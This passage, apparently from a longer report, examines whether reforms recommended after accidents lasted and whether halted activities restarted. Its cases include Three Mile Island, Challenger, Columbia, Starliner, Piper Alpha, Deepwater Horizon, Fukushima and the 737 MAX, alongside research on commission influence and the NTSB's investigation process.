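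The second halt lasted until July 2006. NASA removed the ramp, but smaller pieces of foam elsewhere on the tank could still come off. This time the strongest objections came from inside the agency. The chief engineer, whose office now held the independent technical authority that the Columbia Board had wanted, formally recommended against the launch, as did the head of safety. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter at the space station, so the risk was mainly to the vehicle and the program. Neither official appealed. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely thirteen days later.

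## Which reforms were still in force years later

Each program restarted within three years of its accident. The organisational recommendations had to last much longer, through tighter budgets and the departure of people who remembered the accident. The table shows what happened to the main recommendations.

| Panel | Recommendation | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | One administrator in place of the NRC's five commissioners | Not adopted; Carter strengthened the chairman instead |
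| Kemeny | Permanent outside committee on nuclear safety | Changed to a temporary committee, which lapsed |
| Kemeny | Closer federal inspection of plants | Adopted, with resident inspectors |
| Kemeny | Federal emergency agency to lead planning around plants | Adopted |
| Kemeny | Industry program to set and police safety standards | Adopted |
| Rogers | Safety office with direct authority throughout NASA | Changed; NASA created the office without the authority |
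| Rogers | Stronger central control of the shuttle program | Adopted, then reversed in the mid-1990s |
| Rogers | Flight rate that matched NASA's resources | Adopted, then eroded |
| Columbia | Independent technical authority | Adopted in 2005, then changed |
| Columbia | Safety office with direct authority and its own funds | Adopted in part |

### The safety office after Challenger

The Rogers Commission wanted the head of a new safety office to report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. Fletcher, the administrator, created the office in July 1986, and its head soon began studies of in-flight faults, overtime and missing spare parts. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 17 years later that the head of the office had no such authority and handled policy, advice and budgets, while the safety staff who worked on the shuttle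 still depended on the shuttle program for most of their money.

NASA's safety office meets the five-year test because it was still on the organisation chart in June 1991. But in 1990 the General Accounting Office had already concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It wanted NASA to fund all safety work centrally, which NASA had still not done by 2003.

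The system grew weaker in the 1990s. In 1996 NASA signed a contract that gave most shuttle work to a single company, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over much of the direct supervision, called oversight, while NASA followed the work through reviews and statistics, which it called insight. The agency gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost many of its safety experts.

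Outsiders disagreed at first about whether this was dangerous. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts, found in November 1996 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a team chartered by NASA found that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that the program was using past success to justify taking more risk. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, so that no launch could go ahead without its consent.

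Other Rogers reforms eroded. NASA moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to its Washington headquarters after Challenger, then moved it back in the mid-1990s. The commission had also asked for a review of the parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and NASA shortened its list of them before the shuttle flew again. By 2003 the list had 4,222 items, and NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, allowing the shuttle to fly despite the risk. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

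### One pattern, two accidents

In chapter 8 of its report, "History as Cause", the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the institutional failures behind Challenger had never been fixed. Sally Ride, who sat on both shuttle panels, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia evidence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had written a book about the Challenger launch decision, joined the Board's staff and wrote most of chapter 8. In *Changing NASA*, Vaughan (2006) explains how she thinks the failures persisted.

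NASA's shuttle design allowed neither damage to the O-rings nor foam hitting the orbiter. The first time each happened, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the design could tolerate it. That decision set a precedent. Each safe landing seemed to confirm it, and engineers gradually accepted worse damage, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. Managers also lowered the official warnings. They closed the booster joint problem in NASA's tracking system a month before Challenger flew. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, they gave the event a lower status than earlier losses of foam from the same place.

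Budgets and schedules made these decisions easier. The White House and Congress approved ambitious goals for NASA but kept its funding tight, and Vaughan argues that this turned an engineering culture into a "culture of production". Managers still halted flights for faults they considered dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but they did not make time to thoroughly study a fault that the shuttle seemed to survive.

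The organisation's structure also kept the problem from people who might have intervened, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Senior managers and safety staff relied on the project engineers' analysis, which became shorter at each level of review. When engineers objected, before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's flight, managers asked them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although engineers normally had to prove that it was safe.

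The circumstances of the two decisions were very different, which strengthens Vaughan's argument. The Challenger discussion was a teleconference among 34 people on the night before launch. After the foam strike on Columbia, engineers at several NASA centres had sixteen days and exchanged videos and emails freely. Haste or a few people in one meeting therefore cannot easily explain both outcomes.

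One difference between the accidents fits the theory less neatly. Engineers worried about the O-rings had written memos for months before Challenger, and managers overruled them in 1986. The Board found no similar trail of concern about foam before Columbia's last flight. NASA had expected damage to the heat-protection tiles since the design stage and treated it as maintenance, so hardly anyone was seriously worried about it in the years before 2003.

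Vaughan wrote much of the chapter, so her agreement with the Board is not independent confirmation. The warnings of 1990 and 1999 are better evidence because they were written before anyone knew that another shuttle would be lost. They show that the weaknesses had persisted, but not that those weaknesses made a second accident likely, since 87 missions flew safely between the two. Vaughan acknowledges that any accidents the Rogers reforms prevented cannot be seen in hindsight. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, but two losses are too few to establish that the reforms made flying safer. Vaughan also notes that researchers know little about organisations that started to drift in this way and then corrected themselves, and such cases would be the best test of her theory.

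Vaughan thinks the Rogers reforms failed partly because the commission blamed managers' decisions and poor communication but left out the role of the White House and Congress, which set NASA's budget. Its recommendations were also few and general, so NASA had a lot of freedom in how to respond. Then the goal of building the International Space Station brought back schedule pressure, and budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

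The reforms may even have done some harm by making people overconfident. According to Vaughan, NASA had changed so much after Challenger that many employees believed it was a different agency and, before the Columbia report came out, saw no parallel between the accidents. Board member Steven Wallace disagreed. "It didn't get fixed last time," he said, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*.

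### The technical authority and the safety center

The Columbia Board was more specific. It wanted a technical authority that would control the engineering requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA learned before the report came out that the Board wanted a new safety body, and quickly designed the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC). Its engineers examine difficult technical problems for programs across the agency, including recurring faults that a program has judged harmless. The center was a useful answer to the normalisation of deviance, but unlike the separate authority the Board wanted, it had no control over requirements or waivers. Vaughan writes that people inside NASA resisted that authority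 because it did not fit their ideas of who should be accountable and was hard to combine with existing operations.

In early 2005, a few months before the shuttle returned to flight, NASA set up the independent technical authority recommended by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and placed it under the agency's chief engineer. Michael Griffin, the new administrator, soon changed it. Authority still comes from the administrator and the chief engineer, but it now passes through the directors of the field centres to engineers assigned to each program. Safety and medical staff have similar lines of authority, and the programs do not control the pay of any of these people. The system was in force in August 2008, five years after the board's report, and NASA kept it after the last shuttle flight in 2011.

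The new system is an improvement on the one that failed in 2003, when the shuttle program could waive its own requirements. But Griffin's version is less independent than the Board's, because a centre director usually wants the centre's programs to succeed. It also leaves the final decision to the administrator. When Griffin launched Discovery in July 2006 against the advice of his chief engineer and his head of safety, the system worked as designed, because the reform had made sure that he heard their objections. Before Challenger, the objections did not reach the top of NASA.

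The NESC changed less, keeping its funding from headquarters and still serving the whole agency. It can test a program's claims and give advice, but it cannot stop a flight. The Board's proposal for the headquarters safety office was less successful, because the field centres' safety offices continued to report to their centre directors.

NASA's leaders were also unsure how to change the agency's culture. On 16 December 2003 they asked contractors to bid for a cultural analysis and gave them until 6 January, then extended the deadline by ten days. They wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for the planned return to flight. Vaughan thought this repeated the deadline pressure the Board had criticised. She also doubted that the contractor's survey, with an initial response rate of 40 per cent, could find problems employees did not notice.

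### Starliner, twenty years later

In June 2024, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew the first crewed test of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry NASA's crews. Its propulsion system malfunctioned as they approached the International Space Station, and they lost some control of the capsule before they docked. NASA sent Starliner home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

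NASA published its investigation on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing whether parts were fit for flight, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions.

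This closely resembles what the Columbia Board found, although the pressure in 2003 came from a space station deadline and here it came from the need to keep a second company in the program. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* reported that the investigators also found that NASA's commercial crew program put the company's success ahead of technical rigour, and that the agency's hands-off contract had limited its view of Starliner's development. The 1996 shuttle contract had similarly weakened NASA's knowledge of the shuttle's hardware.

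NASA was also slow to call the Starliner flight a serious accident. Isaacman attributed this to internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). Before both shuttle accidents, managers had treated warnings as less serious than they were.

NASA and Boeing had seen organisational problems before. After Starliner's first uncrewed test in December 2019, a review team reported organisational issues as well as technical ones. NASA announced that Boeing planned to strengthen its engineering board and improve its testing and its reviews of problems, but those changes did not prevent the failures of 2024.

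The Columbia reforms may have helped NASA make a better decision once Starliner's crew was in danger, but they did not stop the program from flying a vehicle that was not ready. NASA reviewed the flight data, tested the thrusters on the ground and decided not to risk bringing the astronauts home in the capsule, and the crew survived. In 2003, managers had not obtained the pictures that engineers wanted of Columbia's wing. The programs also differed in that NASA owned the shuttles but was buying flights on Boeing's vehicle.

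Isaacman could speak frankly with little risk to himself because he took over at NASA long after the flight. He said the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership", not hardware, as quoted in WBHM's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*. His proposed remedy reverses the trend of the 1990s. NASA plans to rebuild its own engineering staff and move from insight back to oversight, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

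### What lasted after Three Mile Island

The Kemeny Commission's two boldest proposals for the NRC were meant to go together, and neither was adopted. The agency still has five commissioners, and the permanent outside committee was never created. Carter set up a temporary committee instead, but it had ended before October 1984, five years after the commission's report.

The chairman's stronger role has lasted. Carter wanted the chairman to run the agency day to day, choose key staff and act for the whole commission in an emergency, and a 1980 reorganisation plan granted most of these powers. This partly answered the complaint that nobody was in charge, although the five commissioners still decide policy together.

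Resident inspectors still work at the country's nuclear plants. The commission deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC had started placing them before the accident. The future of NRC inspections is less certain, because in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations and reduce the burden of its reactor oversight.

Carter may not have expected emergency planning to give local governments so much power over nuclear plants. He gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) until June 1980 to review the plans in every state with an operating reactor. The NRC then made acceptable plans a condition of a licence, so local governments could obstruct a plant by refusing to take part in the planning. Suffolk County, New York, did this in 1983 because it believed that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant. The governor supported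 the county, and Shoreham closed without operating commercially.

One of the most durable reforms came from the industry itself. Utilities were already setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when the Kemeny report came out. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant and compares its performance with the best in the industry. It also accredits training programs, which Carter had asked for. The system's weakness is that INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot read them. Confidentiality may make plant staff franker, though, and the Columbia Board granted it to witnesses to encourage frankness.

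### Why some reforms hold

Vigilance fades after an accident even if nobody decides to abandon it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the energy of the first months would "inevitably dissipate", so it wanted changes to NASA's organisation as well as its hardware. But an organisation depends on annual budgets. In March 2000 NASA presented Congress with a plan to improve the shuttle's safety by 2008, then rejected or postponed nearly all the upgrades. When money was short it also cut safety staff, assuming that contractors would do more. Safety offices are easy to cut because nobody can point to the accidents they prevented.

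Having its own funds seems to help a safety body, although INPO gets its money from the utilities whose plants it evaluates, much as NASA's safety offices got theirs from the programs they checked. But no plant manager can cut INPO's budget after a bad evaluation. A safety body probably needs protection from the particular manager it might embarrass, and can then survive on money from the industry.

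Some reforms also had outside groups with reasons to defend them. Utilities support INPO because an accident at one plant could hurt them all, as Three Mile Island did. Emergency planning gives counties and states a say they would not want to lose. NASA's safety office had no comparable group behind it, and Congress paid closest attention to it after accidents. The permanent committee that Kemeny wanted had even fewer likely allies, since it would have had to criticise both the industry and the NRC.

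Staff turnover can undo a reform even if the rules stay the same. Vaughan observes that newcomers usually accept an existing practice once colleagues explain its logic. When Columbia was lost, Boeing was moving its shuttle engineering work from California to Houston, and many experienced engineers did not want to relocate. The shuttle program had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers estimated debris damage without guidance from California. The foam that struck the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects their computer model was designed for, and nobody asked the more experienced California team for help.

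Someone also has to keep checking that the recommendations are followed after the commission closes. The General Accounting Office's 1987 review of the Rogers reforms came too early to show whether they would last, and its 1990 review could not make NASA change how it funded safety. After Columbia, Congress told the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report each year on whether NASA was following the Board's recommendations, but the panel could only advise. The NRC could put some of the Kemeny Commission's advice into rules and licences and inspect each plant for compliance as long as it ran, whereas nobody outside NASA could do this for the shuttle.

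## Restart and reform counted across more commissions

All three American programs restarted, and some of the reforms are still in force decades later. Three famous cases are too few to show how common such outcomes are. Political scientists have followed up much larger groups of commissions, but few of those commissions investigated accidents, and the researchers looked at whether governments took the advice, not whether an activity resumed.

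### Counting panels and counting recommendations

Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count in a 1975 book on the 99 presidential commissions between 1945 and the end of Richard Nixon's first term. Later writers report his result differently. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, reports that the executive branch or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of the commissions. Hagenstein (1977), in *Commissions and Public Land Policies*, reports that presidents backed significant or major recommendations from 68 per cent of the commissions and that the government carried out such recommendations from 58 per cent.

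Moore (1985), in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, claims that more than two-thirds of commissions had a principal recommendation adopted. He was arguing for a new commission, and his figure looks more like Wolanin's figure for presidential support than the one for results. A safer estimate is between a half and three-fifths.

Even that range is a poor guide to accident commissions, because responding to a crisis was only the fourth most common of the five purposes Wolanin identified, well behind ordinary policy analysis. It is also hard to know what a commission caused. Hagenstein points out that commissions disband after making their recommendations, and that if action follows, other people are ready to claim credit for it.

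Amy Zegart found a much bleaker result for the American intelligence agencies. In *9/11*, a post about her book on the subject, Zegart (2007) says she spent two years tracking every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform made between 1991 and 2001. A dozen studies made 340 recommendations. The government took no action on 268 of them, or 79 per cent, and fully implemented only 35, most of which were suggestions to study a problem further.

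Much of the gap between Wolanin and Zegart comes from what they counted. Suppose ten panels each make 30 recommendations, and the government adopts one important item from each. By Wolanin's method every panel has succeeded, while by Zegart's 97 per cent of the advice has failed. Almost none of the dozen studies Zegart examined followed a disaster, and they included think-tank reports and the FBI's own strategic plan, which had less political weight than a presidential commission.

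### Why crisis panels do better

Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. To qualify, a panel had to be temporary, include at least one private citizen and have only advisory power. He called a panel a crisis commission if the government created it after a disaster or scandal, and an agenda commission if the government created it to advance a policy in quieter times.

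To measure influence, he checked whether the government adopted a panel's main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and officials, and asked them to rate a panel's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. A commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33, and the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, at 4.61.

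In Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, statistical tests compared several explanations for these differences while controlling for other characteristics of the panels. Three of Tama's predictions held up:

- Crisis commissions had more influence than agenda commissions. A disaster makes the existing arrangements unpopular, so officials who want change but disagree about its form can rally around the commission's proposal.
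- Panels appointed by the executive branch had more influence than those created by Congress. Congress takes longer to agree on a panel and name its members, and public attention may have moved on by the time they report.
- Panels with narrow charges had more influence than those with broad ones, because members can agree more easily and then have fewer proposals to promote.

Tama notes the irony that crisis commissions, which leaders often create to relieve political pressure, bring about more reform than commissions whose creators wanted to change policy.

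Tama's best evidence that a commission can cause a reform, not just precede it, is a case study of the commission President George W. Bush appointed in 2004 on the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Bush created it mainly to protect himself in an election year. The commission proposed moving the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work into a national security service. The FBI's director opposed this, and the White House had not been considering such a large reorganisation. Bush ordered it anyway, and had an adviser meet agency heads repeatedly to press them on proposals they were resisting. Officials who had fought the change told Tama that it happened only because of the report.

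The commission on the September 11 attacks fits the pattern less well. Congress created it with a broad charge, so it should have done poorly, but it ranked highest. Tama credits its members' unity and their long campaign for the recommendations. He also found that more than two-thirds of the panels he studied issued unanimous reports, so agreement alone cannot explain success.

### A low bar

Tama counted a recommendation as a success once the government adopted it, whether or not the new arrangement worked or survived. Erik Dahl, who reviewed Tama's book in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), thought this standard was rather low but reasonable, since commissions disband before anyone can carry out their advice. Another reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, gave the example of a civil liberties board that the government created on the September 11 commission's advice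 and that then became almost invisible.

The ratings have problems too. Tama had a median of six interviews per panel, and only two for some. Loch Johnson, a third reviewer, noticed that a terrorism commission scored 3.08 even though none of its main recommendations had been adopted after a year and a half, while an intelligence commission he considered more influential scored 2.78. Johnson had worked for the intelligence commission, so he was not neutral, but the terrorism commission's score is odd regardless. Tama replied that officials' ratings can capture quiet changes that outsiders don't see.

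Tama's two-year limit matters more for accident commissions. By his measure, the Rogers Commission would have been close to a complete success in June 1988, two years after its report, because NASA had not yet reversed any of the main changes.

Zegart counted a recommendation only if it was implemented, and Tama agrees that this partly explains why their results differ. He adds that she studied the 1990s, when no major crisis was pushing the agencies to change. The two results are therefore compatible. Governments mostly ignore advice in quiet times, adopt a fair amount of it after a disaster, and implement less than they adopt.

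The legal scholar Mark Fenster doubts that commissions even get their recommendations adopted. Tama quotes him as rating their influence "from marginal to nil". Fenster made an exception for the September 11 commission, but its success made him uneasy. According to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Fenster on The 9/11 Commission and Institutional Form* (2008), he thinks such a panel is a good model for forcing the executive branch to disclose information but a poor one for making policy, because its members answer to nobody and their mistakes can pass into law while the pressure to act is high. He would limit commissions' legal authority so that politicians have time to deliberate. If he is right, a high rate of adoption is partly a cause for concern.

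Christopher Kirchhoff's Cambridge dissertation, *Fixing the national security state*, is closer to the subject of accidents because one of its two detailed cases is the Columbia Board. The other is the Iraq Study Group. Kirchhoff argues that temporary panels are better than permanent institutions at challenging how a large technical bureaucracy understands its own work. Tama thinks a panel's credibility depends mainly on who its members are, while Kirchhoff thinks a panel has to earn it by finding and publishing the government's errors, which takes an aggressive professional staff.

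The British experiments on public inquiries, in which people judged an inquiry more by its conclusions than by its chairman, seem to support Kirchhoff. He also tracked commissions' recommendations over several years and concluded that commissions are likely to achieve only partial success against entrenched institutions. He helped write the Columbia report, so he had no obvious reason to play down its results.

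### Six more inquiries

None of these researchers recorded whether a halted activity restarted. Recording this for nine well-known inquiries gives a rough comparison with the three American cases. A reform that followed the accident counts as lasting if it passed the five-year test, even if the panel had nothing to do with it.

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 204, which was to be the first crewed Apollo mission. NASA set up its own review board, led by the director of one of its research centres and made up mostly of NASA employees. The board, which reported in April, could not identify what had ignited the fire, but the cabin had been full of pressurised pure oxygen and flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time.

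NASA changed the hatch, the materials and the cabin's atmosphere on the launch pad, and flew its next crew in October 1968. The board dealt largely with engineering rather than NASA's organisation. Members of Congress, not the board, revealed an earlier NASA review that had harshly criticised the spacecraft's main contractor. Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in August 1967. The panel was still working in 1972, so the case passes the five-year test, though through Congress's action rather than the board's.

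**Piper Alpha.** Lord Cullen took 28 months to report on the 1988 North Sea disaster. He recommended moving offshore safety to a different regulator and requiring each operator to write a "safety case", a document that identifies an installation's major hazards and shows the regulator how the company controls them. The Health and Safety Executive took over in 1991, and the government put safety cases into regulations in 1992. Both reforms were in force in November 1995. The government had never halted all North Sea production, so the only restart to count is at the destroyed platform's own oil field, where a replacement platform began producing in early 1993.

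**Deepwater Horizon.** An explosion on this drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers on 20 April 2010, and the well leaked oil for almost three months. The Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling in May and created a commission led by former senator Bob Graham and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

The Obama administration lifted its moratorium on deepwater drilling on 12 October 2010. The Deepwater Horizon commission did not report until 11 January 2011, so its findings could not have influenced that decision, although regulators did not approve the first new well of the kind the moratorium had covered until the end of February. The largest reform also preceded the commission. Two days before President Obama created it, the interior secretary announced that he would break up the agency that both collected oil revenue and policed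 safety. A separate safety bureau opened in October 2011 and was still in place five years after the report.

The commission had wanted more, including a safety authority insulated from politics and led by a director with a fixed term. Congress did not pass a law creating one. It did follow the commission's advice to spend 80 per cent of the water-pollution fines on restoring the Gulf coast, but this did not change the oversight of drilling.

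After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's reactors shut down one after another for inspection, and by May 2012 none was running. Parliament set up an investigation independent of the cabinet, but its ten members did not start work until nine months after the accident. Their chairman, the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, presented their report on 5 July 2012. They called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

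Parliament had already passed a law two weeks earlier creating a new, more independent regulator, and a reactor at the Ohi plant had restarted on 1 July. The Ohi reactors ran for just over a year. The next restart, the first under the new regulator's rules, came in August 2015, 53 months after the accident. The commission's first recommendation was a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator, and the lower house created a weaker version in 2013.

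Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again on 18 November 2020.

Several panels reported in between. One, made up of international regulators and led by a former chairman of the NTSB, criticised how the FAA had assessed the software. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was gentler on the FAA, but it wanted manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems, as airlines already had to. Congress required these systems in a law passed in December 2020, which also tightened the FAA's supervision of the Boeing employees who approve designs on its behalf. A House committee had run its own, harsher investigation, so the panels share credit for the law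 with it. The law was still in force five years after the panels reported. It did not prevent an accident in January 2024, when a fuselage panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it.

**Germany's ethics commission.** Germany had no accident of its own, but within days of the Fukushima disaster Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended its oldest reactors for three months. She then appointed a commission of academics, politicians, church leaders and others to consider the future of nuclear power. On 30 May 2011 the commission reported that Germany could give it up within a decade, and parliament passed a law to do so within weeks. The suspended reactors never ran again, and the last of the others closed in April 2023.

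### The count

The table codes all nine. Months run from the accident to the restart. For the 737 MAX they run from the second crash.

| Case | Restart | Why it counts as a lasting reform | Was the main reform the panel's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 204 | Yes, 20 months, after the report | Congress's safety advisory panel still at work in 1972 | No |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, 17 months (full power), after the report | Federal emergency planning and a stronger NRC chairman in place in 1984 | Yes, in part |
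| Challenger | Yes, 32 months, after the report | Safety office and headquarters control in place in 1991 | Yes |
| Piper Alpha | Yes, about 55 months, after the report (one field only) | New regulator and safety cases in force in 1995 | Yes |
| Columbia | Yes, 30 months, after the report | Technical authority in force in 2008, in altered form | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes, 6 months, before the report | Separate safety bureau in place in 2016 | No |
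| Fukushima | Yes, 16 months, before the report | New regulator in place in 2017 | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, 20 months, after the main reviews | Certification law in force in 2025 | Yes, in part |
| Germany | No | Phase-out law in force in 2016 | Yes |

The result depends heavily on whether the panel has to have recommended the reform.

| Combination | Any lasting reform | Main reform on the panel's advice |
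|---|---|---|
| Restart and reform | 8 | 5 |
| Restart without reform | 0 | 3 |
| Reform without restart | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is almost useless as a test because every case passes. Governments nearly always change something after a famous disaster, and an office or a law can easily survive for five years. Under the right-hand column's coding, which is more informative, eight of the nine activities restarted and six of the nine panels could claim a lasting reform.

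Some of the codes are debatable. Challenger passes only because the test stops at five years, before NASA reversed most of the reforms. A stricter reader could also fail Columbia, because NASA rearranged the technical authority soon after creating it, or exclude Germany, because its panel did not investigate an accident. A more generous reader could pass Fukushima because of the parliamentary committee.

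### What nine cases cannot show

These inquiries are all famous, some because of their results. Safety engineers still study Piper Alpha because Cullen's reforms took hold. An inquiry whose report was ignored would be much less likely to be noticed, so the empty row for "neither" probably reflects the choice of cases. Tama avoided this problem by including every national security commission in the period he studied, but he had no reason to record restarts.

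The count also does not show that the panels caused the restarts. Apollo had a national deadline to reach the moon before 1970, and airlines around the world were waiting for hundreds of 737 MAX aircraft, so it is hard to imagine either program ending, whatever the reviewers wrote. The Gulf of Mexico gives the best evidence that a restart can happen without a commission's approval, because the administration ended the moratorium there three months before the commission reported. The Ohi restart is nearly as strong an example. A proper test would compare similar accidents with and without a commission, but governments appoint one after nearly every accident on this scale.

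Whether an activity ends also seems to depend on what officials already want. Merkel had turned against the oldest reactors before her commission met. Tama describes a similar military case. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, the inquiry's criticism of the deployment hastened President Reagan's decision to withdraw by strengthening the position of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had opposed sending the troops. Germany's panel was also the only one of the nine whose main question was the future of the activity. The charges of the three American commissions did not include that question.

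### Where restart and reform went together

The Columbia Board's members supported both restart and reform. They wrote that they had made all their recommendations "with the resolve to continue human space flight". They also said that without changes to management they had no confidence that other fixes would make the shuttle safer, and they expected people inside NASA to resist those changes.

A reform can even suit the leader who wants to restart. Tama observes in a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, that commissions often propose centralising or integrating the government's work, which gives a president a way to assert power over agencies. Bush did this with the FBI, and Carter with the NRC's chairman.

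The five cases with a restart and a reform on the panel's advice differ from the other three restarts mainly in timing. In all five, the government left the important decisions about oversight open until at least one panel had reported. In the Gulf and in Japan, officials had already chosen their reform and approved the restart, so the reports had little left to influence. Speed alone does not explain the difference, because Cullen took far longer than the Deepwater Horizon commission and British ministers still waited for him. The advantage Tama attributes to quick panels may really come from reporting before officials have decided.

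Apollo is the exception on timing, because NASA's board reported well before the next crew flew. But the board lacked outsiders and a wider view of the accident. Its narrow, technical advice was easy to adopt, as Tama would predict, and NASA acted on it without having to change how it supervised contractors or who could stop a launch. A narrow mandate may therefore raise the share of advice that a government accepts by excluding the advice that is hardest to adopt.

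Among the five, the reforms held best where someone other than the program's managers could enforce them. British operators need an accepted safety case to run an installation, much as American utilities need approved emergency plans. Nobody outside NASA had comparable power to enforce the Rogers reforms.

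## Permanent investigation boards

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year with a budget of about $145 million, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It had 416 employees in September 2025.

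### From the crash site to the recommendations

NTSB investigators are on call day and night, and in 2025 the agency sent them to 242 domestic accidents. They need people who know the aircraft, so the NTSB invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others to join the investigation as "parties". The FAA, as the regulator, takes part by law. Each party provides technical experts but may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect facts and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis.

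Both shuttle panels relied on NASA's engineers in a similar way. The NTSB has an advantage because an airline, a manufacturer and a pilots' union often have opposing interests, so each has a reason to notice if another slants the evidence. The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a company executive discussed an open case with reporters.

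In January 2024, a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX. The immediate cause was missing bolts, but in its formal statement of "probable cause" the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately, and listed the FAA's ineffective supervision as a contributing factor.

In major cases, the NTSB's members vote on the findings, probable cause and recommendations at a public meeting. The board has five seats, which the president fills for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. Staff issue most reports under delegated authority. Members adopted 18 of the 1,436 reports the agency completed in 2025, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

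The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a particular recipient and tracks the response until the agency closes the recommendation. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days, but most other recipients have no such duty. In 2025 the agency issued 131 recommendations. It closed 113 as acceptable, meaning that the recipient had done what it asked or something equivalent, and 12 as unacceptable. Over the agency's history, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

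Zegart found that the government had fully implemented only about a tenth of the intelligence reforms proposed in the 1990s. The NTSB's figure is not directly comparable, because many of its recommendations are narrow and it judges for itself whether a response is good enough. A recommendation that stays open for ten years counts as neither a success nor a failure.

The agency also has more duties than it can perform. Its annual report has an appendix of about twenty pages listing the required pipeline, rail and transit investigations it did not complete.

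### Why it is separate from the regulator and the courts

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, then moved it out in 1974 because it held that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies. The department writes safety rules and, through the FAA, runs air traffic control, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar conflict in 1979, when its staff investigated an accident at a plant the agency had licensed.

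The NTSB cannot write safety rules or bring enforcement cases. Federal law also bars anyone suing for damages from using its reports as evidence, although the facts investigators collect can still be used in court. If the statement of probable cause could decide who pays, the parties would have much more reason to fight over its wording and to hold back what they know. The NTSB is not entirely separate from enforcement, because it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties, and it received 284 in 2025.

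### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. Five weeks later, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations because the helicopter route ran too close to the path of aircraft using one of the runways. The transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

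The rest of the inquiry took almost a year and included a 33-hour hearing over three days. The NTSB published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. On 27 January 2026 its members adopted a final report with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. They traced the probable cause to the helicopter route and the rules for keeping aircraft apart, both the FAA's responsibility. They also found that officials had ignored years of warnings about helicopter traffic near the airport, much as NASA had grown used to damaged O-rings and falling foam.

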